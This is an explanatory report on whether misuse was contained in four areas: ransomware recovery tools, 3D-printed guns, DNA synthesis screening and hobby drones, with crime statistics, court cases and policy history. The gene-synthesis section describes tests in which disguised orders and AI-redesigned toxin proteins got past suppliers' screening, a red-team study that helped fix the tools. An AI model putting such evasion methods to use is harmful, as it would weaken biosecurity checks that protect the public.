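Ransomware victims can sometimes recover their files without paying, because criminals make mistakes in their encryption or police seize the keys. In 2016 the Dutch police, Europol and the security companies Kaspersky and Intel Security started No More Ransom, a website that offers free recovery tools. Security firms built most of the tools, often with keys from police, but volunteers also contributed. Michael Gillespie, who worked at a computer repair shop in Illinois, wrote many free tools and built a website that identifies which ransomware a victim has.

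By July 2022 No More Ransom had helped more than 1.5 million people, according to Europol. A year earlier Europol had estimated that the project had kept almost €1 billion from criminals. That estimate depends on how many victims would otherwise have paid, which nobody knows. Even if it is accurate, it covers five years, and victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 alone, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The project's free decryption tools work only on particular kinds of ransomware, and they can't stop criminals from publishing stolen files.

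Chainalysis initially estimated that ransomware payments fell to about $814 million in 2024. It credited police operations and victims' growing refusal to pay. In February 2024, the NCA, the FBI and their partners seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. Good backups, which each organization had to keep for itself, made it easier for victims to refuse. Yet ransomware gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any previous year. Extortion had become less profitable, but the drop in payments does not show that fewer organizations were attacked.

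## Did anyone contain the misuse of 3D-printed guns?

On May 5, 2013, Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, released the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, and newspapers warned of undetectable guns on planes. But the Liberator was a poor weapon. It had to be reloaded after every shot and tended to fall apart, and a metal detector would have found its firing pin and ammunition, as a King's College London researcher explained in The Conversation.

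Within days the US State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down, using the arms-export rules that had once covered encryption. Wilson complied, but other people had already copied them. In 2015 Wilson's group, Defense Distributed, sued on free-speech grounds, much as Daniel Bernstein had done over encryption code. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the files go online, but several states won a court order that blocked the release. In 2020 the government tried to move most such files to the Commerce Department's export rules, but a court order delayed the change for printed guns until 2021. Those rules treat posting a ready-to-print gun file on the open internet as an export that needs a license. The litigation decided who could lawfully post the files, but anyone who looked for them could find them throughout.

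### What the design groups restrain

A much more capable printed gun, the FGC-9, appeared in March 2020. Its designer, a German named Jakob Duygu, had founded a group called Deterrence Dispensed and wanted people everywhere to be able to arm themselves, even if their governments objected. The design avoided every component that European law controls, so builders did not need a licensed seller, who could have refused them. German police identified Duygu in 2021, reportedly because of a suspicious online purchase, and he died soon after they searched his apartment. Like the source code of the Mirai botnet, the files no longer depended on their author.

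Members of the online groups test each other's designs, report failures and help beginners, much like the "many examiners" that advocates of wide release describe. Their work improves the weapon for both hobbyists and murderers.

Prominent members of the movement have denounced the far-right extremists who use their designs, and a moderator can remove somebody who talks about committing a crime. Neither step affects a person who downloads a file and keeps quiet. The groups don't try to vet downloaders, because the movement's purpose is to give the files to everyone. Its favorite slogan is "can't stop the signal". Duygu's group had no way to stop a little-known pro-ISIS outlet from urging followers to make the FGC-9 in an October 2024 poster, which Elkind (2026) describes in *3D-Printed Warfare*.

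General file-sharing sites have been stricter. Thingiverse, one of the largest, removed gun parts in December 2012, and in 2025 it agreed to screen uploads automatically after pressure from Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney. Bragg also urged companies that sell 3D printers to act, according to Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. Removing files from the big sites probably deters some curious teenagers, but a determined person needs only one site that still has the file, and the specialist sites exist to provide it.

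### Most ghost guns were not printed

American police count 3D-printed guns among privately made firearms, or "ghost guns", which unlicensed people make or assemble themselves, usually without a serial number. Most ghost guns came from kits containing an unfinished frame and the other parts. The companies that sold the kits didn't treat the unfinished frame as a gun, so they ran no background checks.

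In 2017 police sent the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes. In 2023 they sent nearly 27,500, bringing the seven-year total to 92,702. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* puts the rise at almost 1,600 percent, but part of it came from more police departments learning to recognize these guns and submit them. ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample and that some were never used in a crime. It linked nearly 1,700 of the privately made guns to homicides and more than 4,000 to other violent crimes, together about 6 percent of the total. The true share may be higher, because police don't always say why they want a gun traced.

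*Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) points out that ATF's figures don't show how many of these guns came from a printer. The best available count comes from Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. It found 20 cities with five years of police data on printed guns. Police in those cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024.

Even after a tenfold rise, 325 is a small number. Everytown's full data set covers almost 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities, and four ordinary manufacturers made over half of those recovered in 2024. Police will also find more printed guns once they have learned to recognize them. The raw numbers come from police departments, but Everytown chose the comparison and has a stake in the result. Everytown and the sponsor of a California bill to regulate 3D printers announced the bill together, and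 the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026) cited Everytown's figures as the reason for it.

### When kits became harder to buy

Kits were easier to control than files because a business had to make, advertise and sell them. From 2022, governments targeted those businesses. A new ATF rule extended serial number and background check requirements to many kits, California passed its own laws, and several cities sued Polymer80, once the largest kit producer. In 2023, Los Angeles won a $5 million settlement that barred the company from selling its kits in California without serial numbers and background checks. The gun-control site Smoking Gun reported that Polymer80 dissolved in August 2024.

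Police recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, which credits regulation, lawsuits and its own campaigning (*Everytown Releases Annual Crime Gun Recovery Report*, 2025). That figure alone proves little, because criminals might have switched to another brand of kit and police were recovering fewer crime guns of all kinds.

California offers a better test. It had only 12 percent of the crime guns that ATF traced between 2017 and 2021 but 55 percent of the ghost guns, according to a strategic plan by the California Department of Justice (2026). The number that police there recovered rose from 1,572 in 2019 to nearly 11,000 in 2021, according to Piedmont Exedra's *New DOJ report shows ‘substantial progress’ in combatting ghost guns throughout state* (2024). The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and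 Handguns in California* (2026) uses a broader count of all crime guns without serial numbers, whatever their brand, and sets it beside the count of ordinary guns:

| Crime guns reported in California | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a serial number | 3,369 | 13,251 | 10,603 | 8,877 |
| With a serial number | 42,822 | 47,221 | 46,978 | 46,288 |

From 2021 to 2025, the count of guns without serial numbers fell by 33 percent, while the count of ordinary guns fell by 2 percent. A general decline in crime can't explain that difference. The count without serial numbers includes some ordinary guns whose owners had removed the number, but this is unlikely to account for a fall that large. The measures against kits very probably worked, but only partly, since the 2025 count of guns without serial numbers was still more than two and a half times the 2019 count.

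Local results varied. San Diego County's recoveries fell by 39 percent in 2024, from 210 to 129, while the statewide figure fell by 4 percent. The county's annual report credits a mix of enforcement, legal action and prevention (quoted in Times of San Diego, 2025).

Some people who could no longer buy a kit surely found another gun, but the figures show no large shift. The six states that supply most of California's out-of-state crime guns accounted for 10,405 of them in 2021 and 9,762 in 2023, though falling gun crime could have hidden some switching. Printed guns didn't make up for the drop in kit guns either. California's count of guns without serial numbers includes printed ones, so it fell by one-third despite any increase in printing. The 20 cities in Everytown's count recovered 293 more printed guns in 2024 than in 2020, while California alone recovered about 3,000 fewer guns without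 serial numbers in 2024 than at the peak.

National results are less encouraging, since ATF's count of privately made guns was still rising in 2023, a year after the federal rule took effect. Kits sold earlier were still in circulation, and manufacturers, including Defense Distributed, were fighting the rule in court. They argued that a box of parts is not a firearm until somebody finishes it, and that ATF had rewritten a law that only Congress could change.

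In March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that challenge by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. It held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 lets ATF regulate at least some kits and unfinished frames. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the Court didn't settle which products it covers. The decision came too late to explain the fall in Polymer80 recoveries, but it preserved kit sales as a point of control. It doesn't address people who print frames at home from copied files, because they have no seller who could refuse them, as a kit company or DNA supplier can refuse a customer.

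### Where ordinary guns are plentiful

In the United States, most people who want a gun for a crime have easier ways to get one than printing it. Americans reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, according to ATF, while police recovered 92,702 privately made guns, printed or otherwise, over seven years. The figures measure different things, since police never recover many of the guns criminals hold, but they suggest printing has added little to the total supply.

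3D printing can make a much bigger difference for particular people. A teenager or a person with a felony conviction can't pass a background check and may not know anyone who would sell them a gun illegally. Someone planning a single killing may want an untraceable gun. Police say that a printed gun was probably the weapon in the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York. The case shows that printed guns can kill, but not how many deaths they add, because nobody can say whether the killer would have found another gun.

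Printers can also make small devices that turn a semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun. Police recoveries of conversion devices rose by 784 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to ATF. In 2024, 28 cities reported more than 1,100 of the type made for Glock pistols. Not all of these devices were printed, but where pistols are easy to buy, a printed conversion device probably adds more danger than another pistol, because ordinary shops don't sell an equivalent.

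David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, told NPR that the number of printed guns was growing fastest in the places with the strongest gun laws. New York City recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024. Gun-control supporters like Pucino see this as evidence that printing undermines laws that otherwise work, and they want lawmakers to extend those laws to printers and files.

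Gun-rights supporters can read the same figures differently. They can point out that printed guns are still a tiny share of crime guns, that a trace request doesn't mean anyone was shot, and that strict laws seem to lead people to make guns instead of buying them. John Commerford of the National Rifle Association told Lieb that homemade guns are an American tradition as old as the republic, and that measures like the printer laws "only restrict responsible Americans" because criminals ignore them.

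The first two points are fair, and the third is consistent with the New York figures. But California's experience with kits counts against the idea that such rules restrain only law-abiding people, because the guns that became scarcer were ones that police had recovered as crime guns. Home manufacture also doesn't seem to have cancelled out strict laws in general. In 2024 California's gun death rate was its lowest on record and 49 percent below that of the rest of the country, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The whole difference can't be attributed to gun laws, because California differs from other states in many other ways.

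Someone who believes that the constitutional right to bear arms includes the right to make them could accept all of these figures and still oppose the rules.

### Where ordinary guns are scarce

Printed guns should matter more in countries where other guns are hard to buy, and the cases mostly fit that expectation. One data set lists 35 cases worldwide, from January 2017 to June 1, 2024, in which far-right extremists made, sought or planned to use printed guns, or held the files for them. The number of cases per year rose from one in 2017 to 11 in 2023. In 22 cases people tried to make or acquire a gun, and in 12 they had only the files.

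Britain, which bans nearly all handguns, had nine of the 35 cases, more than any other country. That count probably overstates the danger there, because British prosecutors can use terrorism law against suspects who merely possess the design files, and in three of the nine cases nobody had tried to make a gun. The scarcity of guns doesn't explain every case, since many suspects also had ordinary guns and some wanted a homemade weapon for what it symbolized.

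So far these plots have killed few people. The best-known attacker, Stephan Balliet, tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 with several homemade guns, some with printed parts. He wanted to prove that such weapons worked. They jammed repeatedly, and he couldn't get through the locked gate, but he shot two people dead nearby. The FGC-9 came out five months later, so the failures at Halle are a poor guide to what a similar attacker could do now.

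Other users soon took up the newer designs. In 2022 Finnish police arrested a group of neo-Nazis who had filmed themselves shooting at an immigrant family's letterbox with a printed gun. That year masked republicans in Northern Ireland carried two printed guns at an Easter parade, and police in Bradford, England, stopped a car and found one that a gang was trying to sell to other criminals. Three men received a combined 37 years in prison in the Bradford case, the first British convictions of this kind. In Ontario, the number of privately made guns that police submitted for tracing rose from 5 in 2020 to 213 in 2023.

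Jihadists have been slower to adopt printed guns. Elkind suggests this is because their propaganda recommends knives and vehicles, which are easy to get and arouse no suspicion. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged a former National Guard member with trying to supply al-Qaeda with printed gun parts and more than 100 conversion devices, but his supposed contact was an undercover agent. Elkind expects printed guns to remain a supplement to conventional weapons, partly because criminals can still buy conventional weapons on the dark web and may obtain more from the war in Ukraine.

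Police did nearly all of the recorded work to contain misuse in these cases. They used undercover agents, tips from foreign forces, reports of suspicious purchases and, in Britain, a law against possessing the files for printing guns. Their success rate is unknown, because lists of cases drawn from arrests and court records leave out anyone the police never noticed. Hobbyists who owned the same printers and files contributed almost nothing, as the theory of distributed defense would predict.

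The strongest argument for releasing the files comes from Myanmar, where rebels fighting the military government have used dozens of FGC-9s, mostly in ambushes to capture better weapons from soldiers. For people who fear concentrated power more than crime, such use is the purpose of wide release, and the gun's designers celebrated it. But the rebels and the Bradford gang both valued the design because their governments controlled ordinary guns, and any measure that kept it from the gang would also have kept it from the rebels.

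### New rules for printers and files

By June 2026, 11 US states generally banned printed guns and six more required serial numbers on them, according to Everytown. These laws let police arrest people they catch, but they don't prevent anyone from printing a gun, so lawmakers have begun looking for another place to intervene. In 2025 California made it a crime to knowingly help someone manufacture a gun unlawfully, including on a printer. The state also allows civil lawsuits against people who distribute gun files, with some exceptions.

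In May 2026 New York became the first state to target the printers themselves. Its law could require every new 3D printer to compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse to print anything too similar. The requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if a panel of experts decides the technology isn't ready.

California followed in September with a weaker law. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the requirement depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for blocking technology. If none exists by July 1, 2029, the state can stop checking for one. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported that an earlier draft would have made it a misdemeanor for owners to disable the blocking system. Lawmakers dropped that provision.

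People in the industry disagree about whether blocking can work. Physna, which makes shape-recognition software, says the technology is ready. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that his group supports both laws but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The digital rights group EFF worries that printers will refuse to print harmless objects such as pipes and wall hooks, and that sending designs to an outside service for checking would expose people's private work. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that gun parts look too much like innocent objects for any filter to be reliable. He expects that ASTM will never publish a standard, which would leave the California law "effectively neutered".

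Even an imperfect filter could be useful, because people who would never learn to modify a printer might give up after a refusal, and they gain the most from ready-made designs. But printers are a weaker chokepoint than kits were. A gun kit has one obvious use, so the seller only has to check the buyer, whereas a printer also makes toys and spare parts, so the filter has to screen every object. The filter also has to be in the machine, and Decker estimates that the world already has more than 3 million printers. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, notes that California's law exempts printers people already own.

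## Have DNA suppliers and amateur biologists prevented misuse of gene synthesis?

Most people who want made-to-order DNA still have to buy it from a company that can refuse them, just as buyers of gun kits had to. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and in gene synthesis a company joins these units in the order the customer specifies. Researchers once had to extract genes from living things, but now they order them online to develop vaccines, make insulin and study disease.

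Some sequences are dangerous because they belong to viruses or toxins. In 2002 scientists in New York State made a working virus from ordered DNA, without starting from a sample of the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that one of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning about terrorism.

### How suppliers check an order

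A few companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. In 2006 seven of them formed a consortium and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium depended on volunteers, like the group that fought the Conficker worm, and eventually became inactive. Five firms founded its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), in 2009.

Each IGSC member checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with larger public collections. The company also asks for the customer's institution and contact details and checks the name against government watch lists. When the software finds a match, a human expert reviews it and accepts the order, asks the customer for more information or refuses. Many matches pose no danger, because harmless organisms share genes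 with dangerous ones. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, members have promised to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories. They keep their records for eight years.

The expert's time is the expensive part of screening, and its share of the cost grows as DNA gets cheaper. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed to drop human review and have software check orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Epstein and colleagues recount that others in the field criticized the plan and the two firms withdrew it within months. Both then helped to found the IGSC, whose rules require human review. This was a success for self-regulation, because no government had ordered the firms to change course.

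The firms acted out of self-interest as well as public spirit. Under a 2004 US law, anyone who made the smallpox virus without permission faced 25 years to life in prison, and the wording was so loose that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident. The founders of the first consortium wanted sensible rules in place before an incident led to worse ones. A company that sold DNA to a terrorist would also face lawsuits and ruinous publicity.

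According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026), the IGSC has 36 member companies with about 80 percent of the market. That share is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but it measures how much ordinary business is screened, and a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Firms outside the consortium can save the cost of screening and charge less. The US government acknowledges in its new policy that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

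Cheaper tools have reduced this disadvantage. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free screening programs. One is SecureDNA, which began at MIT. It compares orders with its database in encrypted form to avoid exposing the customer's secrets or a list of dangerous sequences. Another is the Common Mechanism from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization. A small firm that uses free software must still pay staff to investigate matches.

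Outsiders know little about what suppliers outside the IGSC do. *Screening State of Play*, a 2024 interview study, received input from only 18 of the 56 suppliers and other organizations contacted. Of those 18, 14 were IGSC members and one was the IGSC itself. Firms likely to have weak screening had less reason than others to respond.

### What four tests found

In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. The fragment was about 0.04 percent of the virus's genome, and scientists had helped the reporter choose a harmless one. The purchase showed that some suppliers were checking neither the sequence nor the customer, though it didn't bring anyone close to a weapon. The first consortium formed that summer.

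The second case is harder to classify. In 2017 news broke that a Canadian laboratory had built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a supplier. Most experts had thought viruses of this type too large and complicated to build. Screening did not malfunction, because horsepox was not a regulated virus and the customer was an established university virologist. But the case showed that suppliers, who can check whether a customer is a genuine scientist, are poorly placed to decide whether the project is wise or whether the method should be published.

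In the most damaging test, made public in 2024, MIT researchers ordered fragments of a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and 36 of the 38 suppliers they tried shipped them. The researchers had deliberately made the orders hard to recognize, so the result overstates how easily a careless buyer would succeed. No US law required the suppliers to refuse. But a refusal rate of about 5 percent is far too low when a buyer needs only one supplier to ship, and even 95 percent would probably not stop a persistent buyer.

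In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in Science that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team generated more than 70,000 variants of known toxins and viral proteins on a computer and ran them through four screening tools. Before publishing, it spent about ten months working with the toolmakers on a fix. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous.

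In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) gave four repaired tools a harder test, using only short pieces of each design. Two detected the pieces reliably, exceeding US guidelines, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and helped lead the original study, so an independent team should repeat the test. Horvitz calls for new methods because AI design tools will keep improving.

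This was the find-and-fix process that advocates of wide release admire in open software. Outsiders found a flaw, the toolmakers repaired it, and every supplier that used an updated tool benefited. But very few people took part, and they worked in secret. The Science team left the riskiest data out of its paper and let IBBIS decide who could see it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) likewise write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Their organization, Sentinel Bio, funds biosecurity work. Secrecy makes sense when attackers could exploit a published weakness before every supplier has fixed it, but it also prevents the public from judging how well the system works.

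### How amateur biologists police themselves

In the 2000s secondhand equipment became cheap enough for people to do simple genetic engineering outside universities and companies. Two enthusiasts founded the network DIYbio.org in 2008, and community laboratories such as Genspace in Brooklyn soon followed. The movement's directory now lists 64 community labs and more than 30 other active groups worldwide.

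Amateur biologists in Europe and North America met in 2011 to write codes of ethics. Both codes commit members to safe practices, openness about their work and peaceful purposes. Their network later offered free advice from professional biosafety experts. Neither code has an enforcement mechanism, and people can buy lab equipment such as centrifuges without signing one.

The student competition iGEM has more power over its participants. It began at MIT in 2004 and now attracts hundreds of teams a year, mostly from universities and schools. Teams must describe the risks of their projects and get permission to use organisms or genetic parts not on an approved list. Safety reviewers can question a team, and the organizers can disqualify one that breaks the rules. These rules work partly because students want medals and usually have a supervisor, so iGEM is weak evidence about a person working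 alone in a garage.

The FBI handled amateur biology badly at first. In 2004 it investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who kept harmless bacteria for an exhibition, on suspicion of bioterrorism. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The FBI then tried to build good relations with amateurs. Agents attended iGEM, visited community labs and in 2012 brought amateurs from several countries to a meeting in California. They wanted lab members to know whom to call if a newcomer asked alarming questions. Some amateurs disliked having the police around, but the approach gave the FBI many more observers than it could have hired. No public record shows whether the approach ever stopped an attack.

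Early fears about amateur biologists exaggerated what they could do. When the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, surveyed 305 amateurs for a 2013 report, only 8 percent worked exclusively at home. Most used shared spaces, where others could see what they were doing, and typical projects were simple. The survey is old, and its respondents were people willing to answer questions about their hobby. Later surveys have found many amateurs with advanced science degrees, and beginners can learn from them in community labs. Amateurs' lack of skill is therefore a less dependable safeguard than it was in 2013.

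The known lapses have mainly endangered the people involved. In 2017 and 2018, a few self-described biohackers injected themselves with untested gene therapies, sometimes in front of an audience, and others in the movement criticized them. In 2017, German inspectors found disease-causing bacteria in a mail-order gene-editing kit that should have contained only a harmless strain. These cases justify worry about accidents and reckless medicine, but no amateur biologist from the movement is known to have attacked anyone with a pathogen.

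Amateur biologists have contributed more to safety than the designers of printed guns have. Most amateur biologists oppose misuse, and sharing a lab gives them a chance to notice it. But a person who plans an attack can stay away from the community, and codes of conduct and friendly visits from the FBI have little effect on people who never join. Federal agents discovered an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas in early 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the discovery led to calls for tighter biosecurity.

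### Why has there been no known attack?

There has been no publicly known attack on people with a pathogen made from ordered DNA. Supporters of self-regulation can credit the suppliers and the amateurs' norms for this. Skeptics reply that hardly anyone has tried, and that the few who might have tried would have found the work too difficult.

Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, skills that they learn by practice and can't easily write down. Epstein and colleagues report that some experts thought the need for this knowledge was a bigger obstacle to misuse than access to DNA. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 made nobody ill. Attackers can also get pathogens in other ways, and DNA screening would not have stopped Aum's attack or the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people in the United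 States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an Army biodefense scientist with lawful access to the bacteria.

A simple model shows how little a quiet record can settle. Over any period:

expected attacks = serious attempts × share of attackers with enough skill × share that screening fails to stop

If attacks are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−expected attacks). The table applies this formula to three imaginary versions of the past 20 years, using inputs invented for illustration.

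| What happened | Serious attempts | Skilled enough | Stopped by screening | Expected attacks | Chance of no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tried and screening worked | 20 | 50% | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| Few tried, the work was hard and screening did nothing | 2 | 10% | 0% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Many tried and screening was weak | 20 | 50% | 5% | 9.5 | Under 0.01% |

The absence of attacks practically rules out the last version but barely helps to choose between the first two. The MIT test helps more. If suppliers shipped 36 of 38 disguised orders, they probably did not stop 95 percent of skilled attackers, and it is more likely that few capable people tried.

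Screening could still have helped. Real attackers may be clumsier than MIT researchers, and some may have given up because a company would check their names. But deterrence and a lack of interest would both result in few recorded attempts, so a low number alone isn't good evidence of deterrence. Better evidence would be a series of refused orders that led investigators to people with violent plans. Suppliers and the FBI may have such cases, but they haven't published any, so there is little public evidence that suppliers contained a serious wave of misuse.

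Twenty years without an attack is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. If attacks happened at random at a steady average rate of one every seven years, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in 20 years. The rate may not stay steady either. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. A single successful attack could also do far more harm than any attack with a printed gun, so even a small remaining probability matters.

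### From voluntary screening to law

The US health department issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010, which some companies considered weaker than their existing practices. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under President Biden, would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. The first stage was due to take effect in April 2025. In May, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the replacement arrived 15 months late.

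The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening came out on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the biggest change is that suppliers will no longer mainly vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening tools, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and report flagged orders to the authorities.

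NIST will also run its own surprise-style tests on both tools and suppliers, attempting what the MIT researchers did. The policy covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own lab, and requires new ones to block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI.

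Experts mostly welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of Science's coverage, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would push companies to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

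The policy doesn't cover buyers who receive no federal money. They account for an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private buyers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start screening. Closing that gap requires a law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 to make screening compulsory for private business too, and the House has its own version. Congress had passed neither bill when NTI reviewed them in mid-November.

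Many of the companies that would be regulated want such a law. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined Nobel laureates, security experts and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers would benefit, because a law would impose the same costs on rivals who now undercut them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench big firms, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But the request suggests that companies that had run the voluntary system for 17 years do not think it is enough.

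Britain published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but following it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a stricter system in December 2025. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen, member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. In October 2026, Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the proposal in 2027.

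China has no national screening rules, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could influence suppliers there, because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign firms will want to keep those customers. They estimate that a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Reducing the risk from the other half would depend on other governments or on suppliers that screen voluntarily.

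## Have defenders kept up with cheap drones?

Shops sell small drones to almost anyone, without the checks that careful DNA suppliers run on their customers. But for more than a decade the biggest manufacturer, the Chinese company DJI, built some restrictions into its drones. Defenses against misuse have varied widely. Hobbyists relied on club rules and software, prisons and airports relied on officers who often had no power to act, and Ukraine relied on a nationwide network of soldiers, volunteers and firms. The long-range drones that Russia fires at Ukraine are military products, but they are cheap enough to pose a similar problem, and Ukraine's defense against them developed partly from hobby technology.

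### Clubs, built-in limits and Remote ID

People flew model aircraft for decades before camera drones existed, and they policed themselves fairly well. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), an American association founded in 1936, has a safety code that requires members to keep their aircraft in sight, give way to piloted planes and avoid flying over people. Clubs can expel members who ignore it. The code worked partly because flying a model was difficult, so beginners went to a club field to learn. A camera drone hovers by itself, so its owner can learn to fly it without meeting another pilot. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began registering small drones in December 2015, nearly 300,000 owners signed up within a month, while the AMA had about 200,000 members.

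Manufacturers could reach the newcomers that clubs missed. DJI first blocked flights around airports in 2013, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted zones and would not fly into them, a method called geofencing. Fortune (2015) reported that users with verified accounts could unlock some zones if they had a legitimate reason to fly there. Like an automatic software update, geofencing protected people from careless owners who had never read the rules. It did much less to stop anyone willing to buy another brand, and the blocking software that New York wants in 3D printers has the same weakness.

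DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States on January 13, 2025, a year after doing so in Europe (DJI 2025). Its app now marks the former zones with warnings based on FAA data, and the pilot decides whether to continue. DJI said the change matched the FAA's approach, which makes pilots responsible. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy team, warned that it would matter most for pilots who know little about restricted airspace. DJI alone had supplied most of this protection, and because it did so voluntarily, it was free to stop.

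Days before the change, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service. The old policy was still in force, so the collision is better evidence of gaps in geofencing than of a flaw in the new policy, which some people blamed.

Incident counts don't show how much the limits achieved. The FAA logged 238 drone sightings in 2014 and now receives more than 100 reports a month near airports, but pilots can mistake birds and balloons for drones. When the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) examined 764 early reports, it found that only 27 described a near miss. The AMA wanted lighter regulation, but the reports were public, so anyone could check its count. Confirmed collisions with piloted aircraft remain rare, and none has brought down an airliner. Civil misuse has mostly been a nuisance, and nobody knows how much of that is due to geofencing,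 training or luck.

American regulators now rely on Remote ID, a system in which a drone broadcasts an identification number, its position and that of its pilot or takeoff point, so that police can find the person responsible. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. A later study by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and colleagues, described by DroneLife (2025), found that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. Sensors detected the signal reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten miles.

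Police also have to use the signal. *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID or how it could help an investigation. Even with full compliance, Remote ID would mainly identify careless pilots, because smugglers have good reason to switch it off. The smallest recreational drones don't have to broadcast, and the drone that hit the firefighting plane may not have been broadcasting.

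### Deliveries to prisons

Smuggling is probably the most common serious crime committed with hobby drones. A drone can carry drugs and phones over a prison wall to a cell window while the pilot stands well outside the grounds. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43 percent more than the year before. Some of that increase may come from staff watching more closely, and an incident can be a sighting with no delivery. But inspectors have found drugs widely available in prisons with frequent drone flights.

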